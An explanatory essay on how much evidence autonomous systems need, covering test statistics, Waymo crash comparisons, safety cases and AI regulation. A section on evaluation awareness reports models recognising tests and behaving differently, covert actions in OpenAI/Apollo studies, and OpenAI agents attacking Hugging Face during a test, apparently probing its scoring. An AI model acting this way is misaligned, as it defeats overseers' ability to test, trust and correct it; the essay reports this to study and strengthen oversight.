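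Blocking actions can't make an agent take a required step either. He, Desai and colleagues' system can check at the end of a task whether the agent has carried out such a step, such as reading a file back after saving it, but by then the agent may have skipped it. An agent could also avoid breaking any rule about payments by refusing every refund, so Yu and colleagues also measure how often an agent completes the task without breaking any of the rules they wrote down. With their monitor, that share rose from 32% to 48% on airline tasks and from 41% to 48% on retail tasks. The retail gain almost disappears if one "yes" from the customer can cover several changes.

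## How much testing is enough?

An autonomous agent that handles refunds can follow every written rule and still tell a customer the wrong deadline. People usually find faults like this by testing the system. If an agent completes 300 test tasks without a mistake, its true failure rate is probably not zero, but the result limits how high that rate is likely to be.

### What a clean record proves

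If an agent fails each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent, its chance of getting through *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 tasks the limit is 3/300, or 1%. An agent that fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. (This doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. That depends on what we believed before the test.)

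The company would need three million tasks without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tasks, so the company would need about 470 tasks to show that the rate is below 1%.

The tasks also have to be independent and typical of the agent's real work. Thirty tasks repeated ten times each provide much less evidence than 300 different ones, because an agent that completes a task once will often complete it again.

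### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to be tested. In 2013, the US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the formula above, a fleet would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years.

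That is the easiest case, because it assumes nobody dies. The table shows the miles needed for three claims, all at 95% confidence. The miles in the last column also give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Show the rate is no higher, with no failures | Measure a similar rate to within 20% | Show the rate is 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
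| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion miles comes from the number of deaths needed for a precise estimate. The margin of error on a count of *x* deaths is about 1.96/√x of the count, so a 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. Small improvements are the hardest to detect, and a fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles to show that it causes 5% fewer deaths than human drivers.

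Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had passed 220 million driverless miles by July 2026. By the table's figures, that is enough to compare injuries but not deaths. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads, where other people shared the risk while the evidence built up, so its record doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's argument.

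The death rate used as the benchmark also changes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. This increase in the death rate alone would lower the requirement from 275 million miles to about 224 million.

### Testing the dangerous moments

Testers learn little from most miles because they are uneventful. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) cites a US defence panel that expected exhaustive testing of autonomous systems to be too expensive. The paper instead proposes testing whether a system keeps to its governing principles across a range of scenarios.

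Suppose a child runs into the road in front of a car once in every 100,000 miles. Testers stage this 3,000 times with a dummy, and the car never hits it. The failure rate is then below about 1 in 1,000, or about one such collision per 100 million miles. Showing the same thing through ordinary driving would take about 300 million miles without such a collision.

The saving depends on the figure of 100,000 miles. If children run out twice as often, the limit on collisions doubles. The dummy also has to appear as suddenly as a real child. The result applies only to this danger, and the total leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of, however often it happens on real roads.

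Simulation lets engineers run scenarios millions of times. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to evaluate a whole autonomous system. They add that existing test methods rely on precise measures of coverage, and that autonomous systems would need far more powerful ones. Even after a billion simulated miles, we know only how a car behaves in the simulated world. If no simulated pedestrian stops or turns back halfway across the road, the car could pass every run and still hit a real pedestrian who does. Engineers can check for such differences by staging some of the same scenarios on a test track and comparing the results.

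Random simulation wastes most of its runs on easy cases. In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing, originally for aircraft collision avoidance, to search for likely failures directly. A learning program controls the surroundings, such as sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable event it uses.

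In a test of a car, for instance, the program might find two ways to cause a collision. In one, a pedestrian hesitates (a 1 in 100 chance) and the camera then loses sight of them for half a second (1 in 1,000), for a combined chance of 1 in 100,000. In the other, the pedestrian suddenly sprints sideways (1 in 10 million). The program would report the first because it is more likely, so the engineers most need to fix it.

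Using a program to search for likely failures is an efficient way to find faults, but it can't reliably show that a system has none. The program may miss a failure, and its estimates of what is likely come from the engineers' model of the surroundings. Finding one likely failure also doesn't show how often the system fails overall.

### Borrowing evidence

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on US roads, so testers can measure injury rates much sooner. Using injuries as a stand-in for deaths assumes that the ratio between the two is similar for autonomous vehicles and human drivers. If a fleet caused 80% fewer injuries than human drivers, but each injury was five times as likely to be fatal, it would kill as many people as human drivers do.

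The ratio may not carry over, because driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared crashes reported by all US operators of driverless vehicles with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The single-vehicle result is firmer, because Jang used a language model to sort the crash reports into types and could not directly check its accuracy on the turning crashes.

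Testers can also use Bayes' rule to combine new tests with earlier evidence. Suppose an agent is either sound and fails 0.1% of tasks, or faulty and fails 2%. It then completes 100 tasks without a mistake. A tester who initially saw a 50% chance that it was faulty should now put that chance at 13%. One who started at 10%, perhaps because the previous version worked well, should now put it at 1.6%.

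Good earlier evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but someone has to decide how much weight to give it. A developer who wants to release a product has a reason to start with a low suspicion. The calculation also leaves out any fault that the tester didn't consider, such as one that appears only in a rare type of task.

### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo has the longest public record of any driverless fleet. The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Waymo's own researchers, covers 127 million driverless miles in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin areas (Awan, 2026, *Waymo research*). They used crash records and hourly traffic counts to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed in the same places, on the same days of the week and at the same times. Regardless of who was at fault, Waymo's cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than estimated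 for human drivers, including 189 fewer between 8 pm and 4 am.

Comparisons between Waymo and human drivers need to account for the time of day. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 am are two to six times the average, and the share of driving done overnight is about four times as high for Waymo as for people, so a benchmark that ignores the hour makes Waymo look less safe than it is.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, compares Waymo's crash rate over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers in the same cities and years. It leaves out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't use then. A ratio of 1 in the table means that Waymo crashed as often per mile as people did.

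| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
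| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Overall, Waymo crashed 68% less often. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In the last three rows the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. According to Human Progress, it found 82% fewer injury crashes with cyclists and 92% fewer with pedestrians. The two studies' cyclist results don't necessarily conflict, because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries, and three crashes are too few to support a conclusion.

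### How far the filtering could mislead

Operators of driverless cars had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real...*, Hughes (2026) objects to how much the reports had to be sorted for the comparison.

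The filter removed 308 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, and without it Waymo's rate would have been about 80% higher than the human one. But Waymo's rate would still be lower than the human one even if many of those crashes were wrongly excluded. Waymo would have needed about 203 crashes to match the human rate, so 139 of the 308 exclusions, or 45%, would have to be wrong. Across all companies, only 16% of the excluded reports showed police involvement. Adding back the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes would still leave its rate about 44% below the human one.

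Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. NAMIC, an association of US insurers, still wants more credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before its members price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

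The injury figures also overstate how safely Waymo drives, because many of its cars are empty. Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk may still be a benefit, unless robotaxis add to traffic.

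Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a fleet "safe", because their benchmark is the average driver rather than a careful and competent one.

### Deaths, recalls and investigations

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the IIHS data, but few would be expected even at the human rate. Human drivers in the same areas were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 1.1 per 50 million. At that rate, a fleet would have a 33% chance of having none in 50 million miles. Over 220 million miles, it would have about 4.8 on average, and still a 14% chance of two or fewer.

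Waymo itself says that fatal crashes are too rare for a direct comparison. They also need careful interpretation. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. A count of fatal crashes involving Waymos includes this one, although the Waymo was stopped.

Crash rates can also miss dangerous behaviour that seldom ends in a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because they might drive past stopped school buses, which is a serious fault even when no child is hurt. CBT News noted in 2026 that the company was still expanding despite a series of recalls and federal scrutiny of particular incidents.

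In one of those incidents, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school in January 2026 and caused minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that by its own model an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Like other reaction models, Waymo's can't show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly outside a school.

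### When the result stops applying

The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts RAND's conclusion but points out that the calculation assumes neither the system nor the way people use it will change. In practice, both change. Sifakis and Harel note that manufacturers now alter safety-critical software over the air, contrary to standard engineering practice.

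Strictly speaking, every software update resets *n* to zero. Waymo's total mileage rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 200 million in February 2026. At that pace, one version of the software would need 9 to 19 months to cover 275 million miles, and Waymo would surely have replaced it by then.

Discarding all the old evidence after each update seems too strict, since most updates change only part of the software. Waymo's record is better evidence about how the company develops and checks its software than about any one version. Teoh and colleagues find some support for this in earlier studies of the same programme, which reported crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers. But a steady average doesn't rule out one bad update. Updates meant to fix a fault need testing too. The school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had again passed stopped buses after the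 company changed the software to prevent it.

A new place can matter as much as new software. Suppose a car crashes once in 10 million miles on dry roads and once in 100,000 on snow. Its record in Phoenix, where it never snows, will be excellent, but in a city where a tenth of its miles are on snow, it will crash about 11 times as often with the same software. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin, its newest city, was 3% above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes, too few to tell us much.

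The human benchmark also varies by place. According to Awan, drivers on surface streets in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. A fleet could easily be safer than human drivers in Memphis but more dangerous than those in Boston.

### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a car, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can sometimes detect from the wording of a task that it is in a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

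An agent's ability to recognise tests can undermine the 3/n rule. Suppose an agent never breaks the rules in tasks it recognises as tests, but breaks them in 2% of all other tasks. If it recognised no tests, it would have only a 0.2% chance of a clean record over 300 test tasks. If it recognised nine tests in ten, its failure rate in testing would fall to 0.2%, and its chance of a clean record would rise to 55%. With a clean record, the company would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1% (3/300), although the true rate in use was 2%.

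Joe Needham, Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues directly measured models' ability to recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92 on the discrimination scale used earlier for agents' confidence, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots.

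This shows that models can recognize a test when asked about it, but not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated tests. That figure may understate the model's awareness, since a model can detect a test without saying so.

The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that alter that awareness. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. Covert actions fell from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned being tested more often, and when the researchers made such reasoning less common, covert actions increased. Some of the improvement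 was therefore probably due to the model recognising the tests. Anthropic also found that suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave somewhat more often.

According to Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in early tests. However, Apollo gave no formal assessment because the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's aims without substantial further work.

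We can't tell from any of these measurements how often a model misbehaves in use. A model that recognises a test may behave as it would have anyway. It may also mistake real work for a test and behave well there too. Recognising a test can even make behaviour worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored.

More realistic tests should help, such as replaying real refund requests with the payment system disconnected, but an agent may recognize those as tests too. A company can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of the agent's real decisions, since the agent can't tell which ones the company will pick. If 300 sampled refunds contain no mistakes, the 3/n limit applies to the agent's real work. The drawback, as with Waymo's miles, is that customers have already borne the risk by the time the company has its answer.

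## What must be shown before a system may decide without a human?

A company that wants to know whether a system is safe before its customers bear the risk has to rely on partial evidence. It may have a proof about the monitor and test results for the camera, but neither alone shows that the whole system is safe. An assurance case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the argument is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes the setting in its definition, so a case made for one hospital doesn't automatically hold in another.

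Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to argue that their platforms were safe, instead of waiting for an inspector to find something wrong.

### A case for a hospital robot

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicines to its ground-floor wards with nobody walking beside it. The robot's top speed is 1 m/s. When it detects a person ahead, it takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². The part of its safety case that deals with collisions might look like this:

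| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will not injure anyone in the ground-floor corridors by running into them. |
| Argument | It detects people at least 2 metres ahead and can always stop in less than that. |
| Evidence on stopping | In brake tests it stopped within 0.7 metres. A proof shows that the monitor brakes whenever the detector reports a person within 2 metres. |
| Evidence on detection | The detector missed nobody in 3,000 staged encounters, so its miss rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. |
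| Assumption | The hospital services the brakes every month. |
| Doubt, answered | Someone may step out of a doorway half a metre ahead. Beside doorways, the robot slows to 0.3 m/s and can stop in about 0.1 metres. |
| Doubt, still open | Everyone in the tests was an adult standing up. The detector may miss a patient who has fallen. |

The hospital shouldn't release the robot until someone has dealt with the open doubt. But the case has a worse fault, which the table doesn't show. The engineers tested the brakes only on a level floor, and the corridor to the newest ward slopes down by 1 metre in 12. On the slope, gravity cancels about 0.81 m/s² of the braking and leaves only 0.19 m/s², so the robot needs about 2.9 metres to stop. If it detects a patient 2 metres ahead, it will still be moving at nearly 0.6 m/s when it reaches them.

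All the evidence in the table is still correct. The mistake is in the argument, which infers "can always stop" from "stopped within 0.7 metres in tests" by assuming that the floor is level. Once somebody writes that assumption down, the problem is easy to fix. The engineers can keep the robot off the slope or limit it to 0.5 m/s there, so that it stops in about 0.8 metres. The hospital also has to tell the engineers before it builds another ramp.

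### Methods for building a case

Engineers need a way to find missing assumptions before a patient does. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published two methods that help. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, 2021) covers a single learned component, such as the robot's detector. It has six stages:

1. Work out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe.
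2. Turn that into a precise requirement, such as detecting 99.9% of people at 2 metres, whether they are standing, in a wheelchair or on the floor.
3. Collect data and show that it covers all these cases.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made in training.
5. Check the model against the requirement with data that its developers haven't used.
6. Install the model and check that it still works with the real camera, computer and lighting.

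Each stage produces part of the argument and part of the system. The open doubt about fallen patients would come up at stage 2, before anyone had collected pictures of only standing adults.

SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments, 2022) covers the whole system. Engineers describe where the system will operate, look for hazardous situations there, and define a safe way of operating. They then set requirements, justify the design, deal with possible failures and verify the result. They must also show what happens if the system leaves the conditions they designed it for. A team that described the corridors carefully would probably have noticed the slope. If the team missed it, a tilt sensor that stops the robot on any unexpected gradient could still prevent an accident, but the team would only fit one if someone had considered gradients.

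UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, was written mainly for driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case, which must address each item on long lists of hazards and mistakes or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor checks the case, and the company must keep measuring whether the argument holds after release. If the hospital's case implies about one near miss a month and the staff report five in a week, some assumption is probably false.

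Neither UL 4600 nor the two York methods set a minimum level of safety. A company could follow all three and still argue competently for a level of risk that patients would reject, so somebody else has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Certification is an independent body's decision that a system meets the regulations. According to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020), current approaches often assume that a system has a finite set of hazards, all of which engineers can identify beforehand, and that this set won't change during the system's life. These assumptions are reasonable for a lift but not for a domestic robot that works among children and pets and keeps learning after purchase.

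Fisher and colleagues propose dividing a system's decisions into three layers, so that certifiers can use different methods for each:

| Layer | What it does | Example in an aircraft | Main kinds of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Adjusts continuously to the surroundings | The autopilot | Mathematical proofs about control, model checking of simplified models, simulation |
| Rules | Follows explicit rules in normal situations | The Rules of the Air | Model checking, proof, automatic searches of the code for common errors |
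| Principles | Handles situations that the rules don't cover, or in which obeying them would do harm | Airmanship, or a pilot's good judgement | Model checking if the reasoning is explicit, and otherwise staged dilemmas |

For example, a failing drone may have to choose between crossing a forbidden boundary into empty land and crashing in a town. The rules layer would keep it inside the boundary. The principles layer should let it cross and tell air traffic control.

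Certifiers would then need to know whether a system broke a rule by mistake, like a car using the wrong speed limit, or on purpose, like a car that speeds to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues note that, when they wrote, German law did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even to save a life, so a car might need different principles in different countries.

The boundary between rules and principles seems the hardest part to certify. A system must not treat so many situations as exceptional that it routinely breaks rules, or so few that it flies into the town. Fisher and colleagues ask how a system should recognise an exception but don't give a general answer. Their layers also require readable rules and principles. A language model has none, so certifiers can apply the stricter methods only to the monitor around an AI agent.

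Fisher and colleagues suggest that certifiers work out their requirements by starting with the licence a human would need for the same job. A pilot, for example, must show physical skill, knowledge of procedures and rules, and a sense of which rules matter most. Some tests for humans don't suit software, such as written exams. People have limited memories and must reason about the answers, but software could memorise them all without being able to apply any. Certifiers should therefore test whether the software can use the knowledge in realistic scenarios.

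Licensing exams also leave out whatever examiners take for granted. They don't test whether a pilot wants to survive or knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, but software won't check for this unless it is programmed to. Regulators also have to specify how much work a system must do, because an air traffic program could prevent every collision by keeping all aircraft on the ground.

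### What authorities demand

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a car to drive without a person monitoring it in order to intervene, but only if the car can do so safely and legally in stated places and conditions. A company takes legal responsibility for how the car drives, and a person who sits in it ready to take over is immune from most prosecutions for its driving. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for small passenger services from spring 2026.

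The UN's regulation of June 2026 applies to manufacturers in the countries that adopt it. Authorities examine the manufacturer's safety management as well as the car, because a company that handles faults badly may make a safe car dangerous with its next update.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach to the British Act. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject the system's output and stop the system. The EU postponed this duty in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The Act leaves cars and aircraft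 largely to their own safety laws.

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but some weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against fast attacks are exempt. An autonomous weapon must also operate within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt an operator for instructions.

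Aviation authorities are the most cautious. The European aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. The guidance covers only models that stop learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates models that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, and recommends starting with low-risk uses.

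| Rules | Must a person watch the system? | Closest requirement to predictability | How the maker shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act | No | Safe and legal driving in the approved places and conditions | Application to the government, under detailed rules that it is still writing |
| UN regulation | No, within the operating domain | Driving at least as safe as a competent human's | Safety case, audit, track and road tests, reports after sale |
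| EU AI Act | Someone must be able to | Consistent accuracy, and limits that the overseer can understand | Technical documents and an assessment, often by the maker itself |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not for each target | Working "as anticipated" against an enemy who adapts | Verification, realistic tests, senior review |
| EASA guidance | Yes, for the systems covered so far | Stated limits on error with unfamiliar data | Checks on the data, the training and the finished model |

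These rules all require predictable limits or average performance, which testing and proof can sometimes establish, rather than a prediction of each choice. The Pentagon's directive comes closest to requiring predictability itself, but its phrase "as anticipated" depends on what the commander expects, and a commander who misunderstands the weapon may expect the wrong thing. The directive partly addresses this by requiring training and controls that operators can readily understand.

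The EU's duty depends heavily on the overseer, and people often miss a machine's mistakes even when looking for them. A stop button is still worth having, but a maker who relies on it in a safety case should have to show that real overseers press it in time.

### Safety cases for the largest AI models

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have started to adopt the safety case from older industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause one, that controls around it would prevent one, or that it wouldn't cause one even though it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might also use a fourth kind of argument, which relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

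Inability is probably the easiest of these to test, but developers can rely on it less as models improve. They then have to argue that the controls work or that the model itself is trustworthy, which is much harder if the model can recognise a test.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. The attack on Hugging Face supports this because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level and make the argument harder to complete than in aviation or nuclear power.

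The documents would cover how developers train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. OpenAI also wants records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model.

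*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how people would review a case. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

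The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that even the complete list wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries that it relies on listing risks one by one. Fisher and colleagues found the same weakness in older certification.

By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and then to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access.

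Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims would fit well in a safety case because each addresses a way the others could be misleading. For example, finding no attempts in internal use is weak evidence that none occurred if the monitors would have missed them.

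But the assessors' access is limited. The blogger's later post, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that they are short pilots and give much less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

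State laws are beginning to require some outside checks. Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says that auditors must have suitable expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, and that a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that California's governor signed two bills in September creating a framework for independent evaluation and audits.

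As Hunton describes it, the Illinois law has auditors check compliance, including with a safety framework that the developer writes itself. This is a weaker requirement than convincing a regulator that a model is safe before release, because a developer could write a modest framework, follow it and pass the audit.

The law also requires developers to report critical incidents. The text from the Illinois General Assembly includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer usually has 72 hours to report, starting when it has good reason to believe an incident has happened. Under a rule like this, a developer that is slow to notice an incident, as OpenAI was with the Hugging Face attack, also gets a later deadline.

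### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She argued that safety engineers should instead try to show how a system could be unsafe.

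The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The case was supposed to find dangers such as fire hazards, but in 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this, and missed the fire hazard.

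A long case can also look stronger than it is. Suppose the main claim depends on ten others, and a reviewer thinks each has a 95% chance of being true. If the ten claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰), even though none looks weak on its own.

One reply is an approach called Assurance 2.0, in which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask the writers of a case to search for reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and to record how they dealt with each one. These reasons are called defeaters, and the doubts in the robot's case are examples. This helps, but the writers are still looking for faults in their own case and may choose doubts that are easy to answer.

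Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. Keeping them seems right, because people who certify a system without a written case still make assumptions, and critics can't challenge assumptions that nobody has written down. But the evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is weak. Industries that use them also inspect, test and train more than others, so it is hard to tell which of these practices makes the difference.

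Independent critics are a better protection than asking writers to doubt themselves, provided the critics can speak freely. OpenAI's dissent report would come from an employee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, write in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of their dismissal has made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety-case programme. If they are right, the dissent report could easily become a formality.

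Good critics also need to know the place where the system will work. The hospital could show the case for the robot to a porter who pushes trolleys down the sloping corridor every day and would probably ask about the robot's brakes.
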